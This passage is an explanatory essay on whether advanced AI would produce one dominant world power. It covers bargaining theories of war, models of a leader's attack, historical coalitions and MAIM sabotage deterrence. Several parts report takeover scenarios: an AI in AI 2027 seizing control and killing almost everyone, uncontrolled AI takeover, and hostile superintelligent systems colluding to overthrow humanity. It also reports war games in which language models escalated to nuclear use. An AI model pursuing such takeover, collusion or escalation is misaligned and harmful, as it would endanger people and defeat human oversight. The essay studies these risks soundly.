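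A single company would have a much harder time. Forethought estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, as Forethought estimates it would just after AGI, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. Forethought later added that faster doubling is more plausible if a software intelligence explosion comes first. The company would also have to keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout, while its own government could see what it was doing.

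### One AI running a whole country

Large organisations have advantages over small ones, yet companies stop growing at some point. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributes this to the cost of coordinating people, which rises faster than their number. Managers pursue their own careers, departments hide information from one another, and owners have to pay for audits. If all the workers were AI systems whose only goals were the chief executive's, nearly all of these costs would disappear. A country could then put its whole economy under copies of one AGI and outcompete any country that refused to.

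This is a good reason to expect individual powers to become more centralised, but a weaker reason to expect only one power. If several countries have similarly good AI, they can all reorganise in the same way. A single winner emerges only if some refuse, or if the advantages of size continue beyond the scale of a whole country. Suppose doubling a power's resources multiplies its output by 2.2. A power with half of the world's resources would then produce 10% more than two rivals with a quarter each combined, even if all three were equally well run. This advantage could compound, though the two rivals could recover it by merging.

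The savings Dai describes also come only from removing conflicts of interest. An economy run by copies of one system would have a new weakness, because an enemy who found a flaw in one copy might be able to exploit it in all of them.

### The first AGI project as a world government

An intelligence explosion could produce a singleton before rivals had time to outgrow one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note presented as work in progress, starts with who would control the first AGI. Someone has to decide what the system should do when its written instructions are unclear, and the obvious candidate is the governing board of the project that built it. If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, that board would control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while nobody else had anything comparable. The board might automate almost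 the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent them from developing superintelligence. It could then choose whether to give power back.

For rivalry to end this way, a project must be able to control its AI, progress must be fast enough and last long enough to put the project far ahead, and it must depend little on outsiders during that time. Forethought says present evidence cannot rule out an intelligence explosion that meets these conditions, but doesn't claim to know whether one would. Other possibilities in the note include bottlenecks that let competitors catch up soon and a takeover by AI that nobody controls.

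Whether an AI project could become a world government also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government has no authority above it, but other states could threaten war or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips unless it gave them the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. An alliance of governments would be harder to threaten, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful states outside.

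These threats are the best reply to the argument, but they work only if rivals notice the danger in time and the leader believes the threats. Forethought also recognises that the prospect of a world government could make outsiders more likely to steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or launch strikes. It therefore recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that their sovereignty is safe.

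### A second transition

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even if several powers survive the arrival of superintelligence, one of them could still win later, in what he called a second transition. A new breakthrough, for instance in AI design or nanotechnology, might be large and sudden enough to give one power a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom imagined two projects that become superintelligent a few days apart, a gap that doesn't matter at first. But once research moves thousands or millions of times faster than it does now, the leader might finish the next decisive technology in hours, long before its rival. Bostrom also thought that a power would be more likely to use its advantage at this stage, because it would have superintelligent advice about its options. Retaliation would also deter it less, since a digital population that lost nine-tenths of its members might be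 able to restore them from backups.

Bostrom himself offered the main qualification, that a breakthrough is dangerous when it is fast compared with everything else happening at the time, including its spread to others. If spying and copying speed up as much as research does, a lead of a few days is worth no more than it was before.

His argument can be repeated for a third transition and a fourth, so the divided world has to survive every one of them. But Bertrand Russell used similar reasoning around 1950 to predict that by the end of the century the world would have suffered a ruinous war or come under a single government, unless something quite unforeseen occurred. Neither happened. One likely reason is that no state found a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, so the balance that protected the powers in the 1960s still protected them in 2000. If technological progress slowed or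 stopped, a single power would also have fewer chances to pull far ahead of the others.

### Why powers that can bargain might still fight

War destroys things both sides could have kept, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. He imagined two parties who can divide $100 by agreement or fight for all of it. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each of them $20. War is worth $30 to each side on average ($50 minus $20), so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

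More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*A and *c*B be what each side would lose by fighting, whoever wins, as a fraction of the prize. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace when A's share is between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. This interval, called the bargaining range, runs from 30% to 70% in the example.

Having a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war makes peace more likely, but it does less to keep the weaker side independent. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range shifts to between 60% and 100% of the prize, and A can demand most of it without fighting. A singleton could form through a series of such settlements.

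As in Powell's model, hidden information can stop the parties from finding a settlement. If each side is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war, and they cannot both get that much from $100. Governments could in principle compare what they know, but they have reasons to bluff and to keep secrets. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan could not correct the mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work.

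AI could make it harder for rival powers to judge each other's strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can show how many data centres a rival has but not which algorithms run inside them. A power that proved its strength by demonstrating a secret cyberweapon would also show its rival which weakness to fix.

*The Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) lists the costs of peace as a separate reason for rational parties to fight. Suppose each side in the $100 example gets $50 but has to spend $25 of it on deterring the other. Peace is then worth $25 to each side, and war is worth $30 if the winner no longer needs the weapons. Powers in a permanent AI arms race might make the same calculation.

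The problem most relevant to an intelligence explosion is a shift in power that both sides foresee. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values next year's prize at 90% of this year's. If they went to war, the winner would take every prize from then on, a total worth 10, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 1. A would have a 40% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance in any later year.

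If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1, so A will be able to demand 90% of the prize in every later year. Even if A gives B the entire prize this year to keep the peace, B's total is only 1.9, so B does better to attack now.

A and B would both prefer a permanent division that gave B 55% and A 45% to war now. The division would be worth 5.5 to B and 4.5 to A, while war now is worth only 5 to B and 3 to A. But next year war would be worth 7 to A, so A would have good reason to demand more, and B knows this. A cannot credibly promise to keep to the division, because nobody is strong enough to punish A for breaking that promise.

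Fearon's general condition for such a preventive war is δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*B(1 − δ)². Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value of next year's prize relative to this year's, and *c*B is B's cost of war measured in yearly prizes. With the other numbers unchanged, B would attack even if A's chance were going to rise only from 40% to 46%. The threshold is this low because, in the model, A makes all the demands and keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. If they split those savings evenly, A's chance would have to rise above about 56% for B to attack.

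Even with A's chance of winning set to rise to 80%, B prefers peace if the damage it would suffer from war exceeds 5, half the value of the entire future. But peace would let A take everything after the first year. B could prevent this only by committing in advance to fight rather than accept A's new demands. A nuclear deterrent can serve as that commitment, but only while the rising power cannot disable it.

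In this model B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than an attack. German leaders had a similar fear of Russia in 1914. A stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. However, Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and the fear made them readier to risk a war if it didn't.

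Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind Fearon's commitment problems, including those that come from a first-strike advantage. An intelligence explosion could cause a larger and faster shift than any in history. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. That figure is a personal judgement, but a rival government could consider an attack even if it thought the chance was lower.

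The theory explains how such a war could be rational without showing that it is likely. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Real leaders may also fail to notice a shift in power until it is too late to attack, or hope that the rising power will stumble.

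A rising power can sometimes prevent war by giving away part of what is making it stronger. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets the practice in this way. Computing power would suit such deals well because a leader can transfer chips in small amounts until neither side expects a large shift in power. Algorithms are harder to include because a leader cannot prove it has revealed its best one. A leader that shared enough to remove its rivals' reason to attack would also give up its chance to rule them.

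## The case that rivals can keep one another in check

If rivals could keep up with the leader or combine against it, they would not have to rely on its generosity. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in January 2026 that they probably could. He thinks a single power will emerge only if several demanding conditions all hold, and that the evidence leans slightly against this. He also calls confident predictions on the subject foolhardy.

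### A lead too short to use

Suppose a developer's AI has begun to improve itself and the nearest rival is a few months behind. Millidge's first condition is that the AI must double in ability in much less than those few months. Otherwise the rival's AI starts improving itself when the leader is only a doubling or two ahead. Training runs that take months make such fast doubling unlikely in a close race, and new chips and power supplies take months or years to arrive however clever the AI is. Older scenarios allowed for doublings within hours because the AI in them thought at the speed of a computer's processor, billions of steps a second. Today's systems produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second.

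The returns to self-improvement matter as much as its speed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. By the same logic, diminishing returns shrink a lead. In this table, a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months later:

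| How ability grows | Leader's ability relative to its rival's after 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square of time (diminishing returns) | 4 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| By doubling every six months (constant returns) | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| In proportion to 1/(3 − *t*), with *t* in years (increasing returns) | 1.25 times | 1.5 times | 6 times |

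Millidge thinks diminishing returns are more likely. Developers have had to multiply the resources they put into training to achieve each further equal cut in a language model's prediction errors. Training methods have also become more efficient at a fairly steady yearly rate while the field has grown rapidly, which suggests that each researcher now adds less. But this evidence is indirect, because nobody knows how a given cut in prediction errors translates into the ability to win a war. The estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues cite suggest instead that progress will accelerate. Millidge also concedes that an AI might learn new skills without retraining, or rewrite the software around it much faster than anyone can train a new model.

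A developer with a large lead in AI would still have to turn that lead into power over its rivals before they caught up. Millidge expects that winning elections or buying up the world's chips and talent would take too long. A biological attack might take weeks or months to prepare. The quickest method is to break into a rival's computers and delete its models or quietly corrupt them, and he suspects that a self-improved AI would be very good at this. His case for many powers therefore depends heavily on how well the rivals protect their computers.

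### Several against one

A leader could also win slowly, by outgrowing the others. Millidge compares this with strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which more land brings more cities, science and soldiers, and these bring more land. Against computer opponents, a player who gets ahead usually keeps growing until victory is certain, but human opponents can see what is happening and gang up on the leader. Millidge expects competing AI powers to act like the human players.

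Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's strength and four rivals have 15% each. The leader outweighs any two of them, but three together have 45%. The four have about nine years under the first set of growth rates used earlier, or 17 months under the second, before the leader outweighs all four combined. The leader can use that time to bribe some of them not to join the others, much as the threatened power does in Niou and Ordeshook's model.

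In the games, shifting alliances usually harden into two blocs of almost equal strength, which fight until the game ends. A world like that would stay multipolar but would not be peaceful. Millidge also admits that the games favor coalitions more than history did, because players can talk instantly and care only about winning, whereas the rulers of past empires communicated slowly and wanted many things besides relative power. He suggests that AI powers might escape the endless war by agreeing to divide the universe in proportion to their strength.

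### When an attack is worth the risk

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the race to three lengths of time. In their simplest model, the first AI system to become powerful plans an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second plans a defence. Let *A* be the time needed to prepare the attack, *D* the time needed for the defence, and *L* the second system's lag behind the first. The first system becomes the sole power if its attack is ready before the defence, which happens when *A* < *L* + *D*. The time each system takes to become powerful cancels out because both go through the same process.

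In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack takes 30 and the defence takes 3. The defender is usually ready after 18 units, before the attack is complete, so the chance of a single power is about 0.3%. In another, the lag is 60, the attack takes 6 and the defence takes 3, and the leader almost always wins before its rival has begun its defence. They tentatively think it quite likely that the attack will take less time than the lag, or less time than the defence. Either would be enough for the leader to win, so the simplest model favours a single power.

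Rivals fare better in the model once the leader can choose not to attack. Suppose the leader assigns a value of *V* to victory, *F* to a failed attack, and *N* to leaving its rival alone. An attack is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds (*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*). With *V* at 100, *N* at 60 and *F* at 50, that threshold is 20%. If retaliation would lower *F* to −100, the threshold rises to 80%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

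Additional rivals make the attack harder because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has a 90% chance of defeating each, and these chances are independent, it has an 81% chance against two and a 73% chance against three. A leader that needs at least an 80% chance would attack two rivals but not three. However, the chances might not be independent. If all the rivals run similar software, a flaw they haven't discovered could let the leader defeat ten of them as easily as one.

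A power might also hold back because it doesn't know whether it is ahead. Suppose an attack takes five months to prepare, a defence takes two, and one power is six months ahead of its rival. Counting from when the leader starts, its attack could be ready in five months, but the laggard's defence would take eight. The laggard's attack would take 11 months, by which time the leader could long since have built a defence. A power that thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard therefore has at most an even chance of attacking successfully, which gives it good reason to build its defence first.

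In Powell's and Fearon's models, by contrast, uncertainty about a rival can cause war through misjudged demands, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out. Their model also treats the contest as a single event, in which a successful attack permanently disables a rival and a completed defence permanently protects the defender. If a later breakthrough reopened the contest, as in Bostrom's second transition, the defenders would have to win again.

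### If the second-strongest power advances too

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people. In one of its endings, a single AI takes control of the world and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same, even though the scenario also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

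Buterin estimated that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings of infection threefold, and even simple boosts to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold, which he thought enough to stop any existing airborne disease, including measles. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

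The defences need not be perfect to deter an attack. A power with a strong position would risk losing it by attacking, so a high chance that the attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, better defences lower the leader's chance of success, and its existing advantages raise the value of leaving others alone. Buterin concludes that spreading AI technology helps to preserve a balance of power, and that a race for supremacy is dangerous. His argument holds only if the leader doesn't control everyone's security forces, can't hack all their defences at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

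Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that power would already be too concentrated by then. He thought the defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead, and said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, who also took part in the discussion, thought six months would matter little because building the physical means of a takeover would take years. They could both be right about different attacks. Six months may be decisive if software alone can disable a rival, but not if the attacker first has to build thousands of factories.

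Abram Demski replied to Kokotajlo that all the best AI systems in *AI 2027* belong to one alliance, so people would have to get their defences from the same systems that planned to attack them. Even hundreds of companies might not produce independent systems if they all used similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden added that several superintelligent systems hostile to humanity would probably cooperate to overthrow it and divide the spoils. A and B's plan to destroy C showed that coalitions can form against the weak as well as the strong.

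Buterin also has a weaker answer to conquest than to annihilation. A country whose people survived a plague and whose power grid survived a cyberattack would still have to stop the leading power's army of robots and drones.

### How close the developers are in 2026

The leading AI developers are close by at least one measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Those changes include cases in which a company's new model overtook its own earlier one.

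The scores are also close together. Epoch AI gave 159 points to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 157 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 155 to Meta's Muse Spark, all released between February and April 2026. The uncertainty range around each score is 10 to 12 points wide, so the index can't reliably rank the four.

Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January at four months, compared with three in an analysis from October 2025. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. By that comparison, the lag looks much longer. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to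 Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period has come from the United States.

These figures describe products, and a close race between products is weak evidence of a close race between powers. Most of the leading companies are in the same country, and if its government can command them, they amount to a single power however fiercely they compete. The government could also merge their projects, as happens in one ending of *AI 2027*. A company can be influential without being independent of the state. Segal describes in *The AI Balance of Power* how the American defence department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. He considers it unresolved whether companies or states should govern AI.

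Two powers with equally good models can also differ greatly in how many copies they can run. Segal puts the American share of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75%, and China's at 15%. With equally good models, the United States could therefore run about five times as many copies as China. These shares also weaken the coalition argument. If computing power were the only source of strength, China and every other country together would have 25%, and no coalition could outweigh the leader.

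Leadership in AI isn't a country's only source of power. Russia has no leading AI developer but has thousands of nuclear warheads, and China has the world's largest manufacturing industry. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states are trying to gain an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent. Segal doubts that most of them can achieve independence in AI, but a coalition might need what they already control.

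The index can also miss a growing gap. A company that keeps its best model for its own research appears no stronger than before, and its rivals can't study that model. Frequent changes of leader are good evidence that competitors can now copy or match one another's public products, but not that they could keep up with a leader that sold nothing and had AI do its research.

### How often coalitions have succeeded

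Most research on balancing has looked at modern Europe, where several attempts at domination failed. In 2007 the political scientist William Wohlforth and eight colleagues tested balance-of-power theory elsewhere, using eight case studies that together covered more than 2,000 years. The cases included Assyria in the ancient Near East, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Warring States of China, and the Aztec and Inca empires. For each, they asked whether states tried to balance against the strongest and whether those attempts succeeded.

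"Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History" examined eight cases from outside modern Europe and found no general tendency towards balance. In most of them, one state eventually dominated its neighbours. The Greek defeat of Persia in 480 and 479 BCE is the best-known case of successful balancing, but only about 30 of several hundred Greek cities joined the alliance, and some fought for Persia. The eight cases are not a random sample, and several are famous because an empire won, but they are enough to show that rival states do not always keep one another in check as they did in Europe.

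Victoria Tin-bor Hui, one of the nine, had already compared ancient China with early modern Europe in a 2005 book. Both regions had many states that made war, spied on one another and formed alliances, but only China ended up as an empire. Hui attributes the difference mainly to what rulers did. From 356 BCE, the western state of Qin transferred much of its nobility's power to appointed officials, gave land to peasants and conscripted them into a mass army. It also broke up hostile alliances with bribes and separate deals. European rulers more often hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold public offices, which helped them in the short run but weakened them later.

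The other Chinese states sometimes combined against Qin. In 296 BCE an alliance of three forced it to give back land. But in 284 BCE Qin and four other states crushed Qi, the strongest eastern state and the one best able to resist Qin. Between 230 and 221 BCE Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another. Qi stood aside while the other five fell, and then surrendered.

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe stayed divided because most would-be emperors were too weak to need stopping, rather than because their rivals were better at balancing against them. Rome ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's population at its height, and he estimates that no later state held more than about a fifth for long. After Rome fell, kings lost much of their ability to collect taxes and paid their soldiers in land, so power passed to nobles, bishops and towns.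 Charlemagne's grandsons divided his empire less than 30 years after his death. Mountains and seas also made Europe harder to unite, and most of it was far from the steppe, whose mounted armies had encouraged the growth of large defensive states in China.

Coalitions mattered more once European states had grown strong enough to attempt conquest on that scale. Even then they often failed at first. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. Prussia went to war with him the following year and lost most of its army within weeks. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did not all fight him at the same time until 1813. They were able to do so because they had all survived his earlier victories, whereas a coalition against an AI power might not survive its first defeat.

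### What AI would change

Coalitions have often failed because of free-riding, in which a power enjoys an alliance's protection without contributing to it. Suppose a leader threatens five powers and any three can stop it. Each gains 10 if the leader is stopped and loses 3 if it joins the coalition. A power does better to join if exactly two others do, because it gains 10 and loses only 3, but it does better to stay out if three others have already joined. When the five can't agree on who should join, one equilibrium is for each to join with a probability of 66%. Fewer than three then join about 22% of the time, although all five would be better off with a coalition of three.

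AI could help the five powers settle their roles quickly. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that programs able to read one another's code could verify in advance that their partners will keep an agreement. Each power would still have to prove that it actually runs the code it shows. Reliable promises would also help a leader buy off members of the coalition.

States also often fail to check a rising power because they recognise the threat too late. Qin's rivals had 135 years between its first great reforms and its final victory, and its growing army was hard to hide. An AI power could grow in months, and its rivals might not know how good its algorithms were. AI analysts could spot warning signs sooner, and governments already know that a dangerous lead is possible. But states that see a threat can still choose the wrong target, as the coalition of 284 BCE did. Today's equivalent would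 be to unite against the developer that publishes the most impressive results while a more secretive one pulls ahead.

If leaders relied on AI for advice in such a crisis, the advice might lead to war. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4, in simulated conflicts. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, though they rarely used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered. Threats more often made the opponent escalate than back down.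 These games can't show what the same models would recommend to a real government, because no real lives are at stake and the models are told to act as national leaders. The setup also affects the results. In Payne's games, a deadline made one otherwise cautious model much more aggressive. Neither study tested whether rivals would form coalitions to balance a stronger power, since Payne's games had only two sides and Rivera and colleagues measured escalation.

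Conquerors' main problem has been governing what they took. Wohlforth and colleagues found that a dominant state's administrative capacity explained how far its power extended better than balancing did. Messages took weeks, governors rebelled and local officials kept the taxes. The Qin dynasty collapsed about 15 years after unifying China, in a revolt that began when conscripts delayed by rain rebelled rather than face execution for being late. New states arriving from outside a region also limited some empires, but no unconnected states remain on Earth.

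AI would probably weaken this limit on conquest more than it would help coalitions. If the workers and officials were copies of one loyal system, as in Dai's argument, a conqueror could govern distant provinces without trusting anyone in them. The conqueror would need only good enough AI, while its rivals would need to develop ways of trusting one another, use them before the leader was too strong, and agree on who the leader was. Balancing may therefore be less reliable among AI powers than it has been historically.

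Nuclear weapons make the record less informative about the present. A state that has them may be able to punish a conqueror without any allies, whereas none of Qin's victims could have destroyed its cities after losing the war. Some strategists hope the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects could have a similar effect. A single power could then deter the leader, provided the leader could not disarm it first.

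## Whether attack beats defence, on Earth and in space

Herd's race to strike first assumes that a small attacker can destroy a much larger defender. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* assumes that better filters and sensors can blunt even a superintelligent attack. Both assumptions concern the balance of attack and defence, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence. If one dollar of attack cancels three dollars of defence, a power can threaten a rival with three times its resources, so size gives little protection. If the ratio is reversed, a power with a quarter of the world's resources can just hold out against everyone else combined.

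### Strength, surprise and speed

The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in 1978 that this ratio doesn't settle whether it is better to attack or to wait with the forces that already exist. Suppose two equal powers each have 100 missiles in fixed silos. Each missile carries three warheads, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. Whichever power fires first can destroy all the other's missiles with 67 of its own and have 33 left, so each has a strong reason to go first. Putting the missiles on submarines would remove that reason, even if the number of warheads stayed the same.

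A simple formula captures the effect. Say a first strike costs *I* to prepare, brings *V* if it succeeds, and costs a further *D* if it fails and the victim retaliates. If π is the chance of success, the smallest prize that justifies the strike is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100:

| Chance that the strike succeeds | Smallest prize that justifies it |
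|---|---|
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 10% | 910 |

Hidden submarines make a nuclear first strike unlikely to succeed, so hardly any prize is worth attempting one. The same paper argues that a race to AGI has no such safeguard. It claims that the follower gains nothing by waiting, because a leader that controls its system will dominate the follower completely and a leader that loses control will ruin them both. This assumes that the leader would dominate at once, but a nuclear-armed follower would still have its submarines when the leader completed its AGI.

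Secrecy can help attack or defence. A submarine that nobody can find protects its owner, but a flaw in its communications that only the enemy knows about helps the enemy attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

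The speed of AI-driven research matters because military equipment lasts for decades. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. A century's worth of progress would then arrive by 2040. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed, but detection would already be 50 years more advanced than planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired. AI might also speed up research on hiding submarines, so the example is better evidence that the balance could change quickly than that it would favour the hunter. Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders for the paper, and none of the leaders was confident of predicting how AI would affect international security.

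Fearon, whose theory of war came up earlier, is less worried because he thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligent attacker would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

### Deterrence by sabotage

AI projects themselves are easy targets at present, and one proposal for keeping the peace relies on that. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a system of deterrence they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.)

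A state could lose its AI project to rivals, who might begin with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The last of these did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

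Each state must also be able to tell when a rival has crossed a line. The most important line in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect an attempt at dominance to go through this stage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that rivals could both see and stop it. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies also have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

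In theory, a state that expects sabotage will hold back because it has little to gain from racing. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND objected that a state loses about as much by stopping as by being attacked, since its programme ends either way. That depends on what the state gets to keep. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to it, its ordinary AI industry is worth 40, and a wrecked programme is worth nothing. If the state has to give up only the recursion, it keeps the 40, so it does better to hold back unless it has more than a 40% chance of finishing before the saboteurs stop it. If it has to give up the industry too, it keeps nothing, and any chance of finishing is worth taking.

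So the threat must not cover ordinary AI work, and saboteurs must be able to tell such work from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods. If it also refused all inspections and talks, it would remove any doubt about its intentions. That last benefit is mixed, because rivals who were certain of its intentions might go to war.

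### What a saboteur can see

Most of the criticism concerns detection. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would watch chips, computing power and data centres, and so might miss progress that came from better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed much less hardware than their American competitors. A government could also mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the buyer was planning a national cloud computing service.

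False alarms might outnumber real ones even if the spies were good. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of attempting a recursion in any given year. Its opponent's intelligence service detects 90% of real attempts, but also raises the alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones on average. A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about five times out of six.

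Arnold raises three further difficulties. The United States has at least a dozen companies and laboratories working on frontier AI, some with several sites. A state that spies on a rival to monitor it can also steal the rival's methods and catch up. If each side suspects the other is about to attack its data centres, both have a reason to attack first.

Estimates also differ on how much time a saboteur would have. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years. If the process were faster, they say, the same inspections could enforce an earlier limit.

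Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such a line can be clear. The launch of a nuclear missile is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. The reply is that a vague line can also deter. American generals have indicated they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how bad the attack would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

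The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, but a recursion is a matter of degree. A rival government would have to decide how much of a company's research must be automated to justify sabotage, and it might have only the company's own figure to go on, such as Anthropic's 26%.

### When the targets are harder to hit

AI projects might not stay such easy targets. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could train a model across many small sites or move their data centres underground. Developers could also rebuild what an attack destroyed. Copies of a finished model would survive elsewhere, so saboteurs would have to attack before training finished or keep cutting the model's owner off from computing power.

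One reply posted beneath their essay is that states which value mutual vulnerability could agree to keep computing centralised and poorly defended. But governments have other reasons to protect their AI, since weak security also lets criminals and smaller states steal the models. Millidge's case for a world of many powers depends on rivals protecting their computers well enough to survive a leader's cyberattack, whereas under MAIM the leader's computers must stay exposed. Both conditions could hold only if security protected the followers but not the leader.

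Better cyber defences might even make war more likely. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would choose to bomb. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so China might rather risk American domination than risk attacking American data centres. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They think war would be much more likely if the rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion, and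 note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. So the credibility of the threat also depends on whether an intelligence explosion can be detected.

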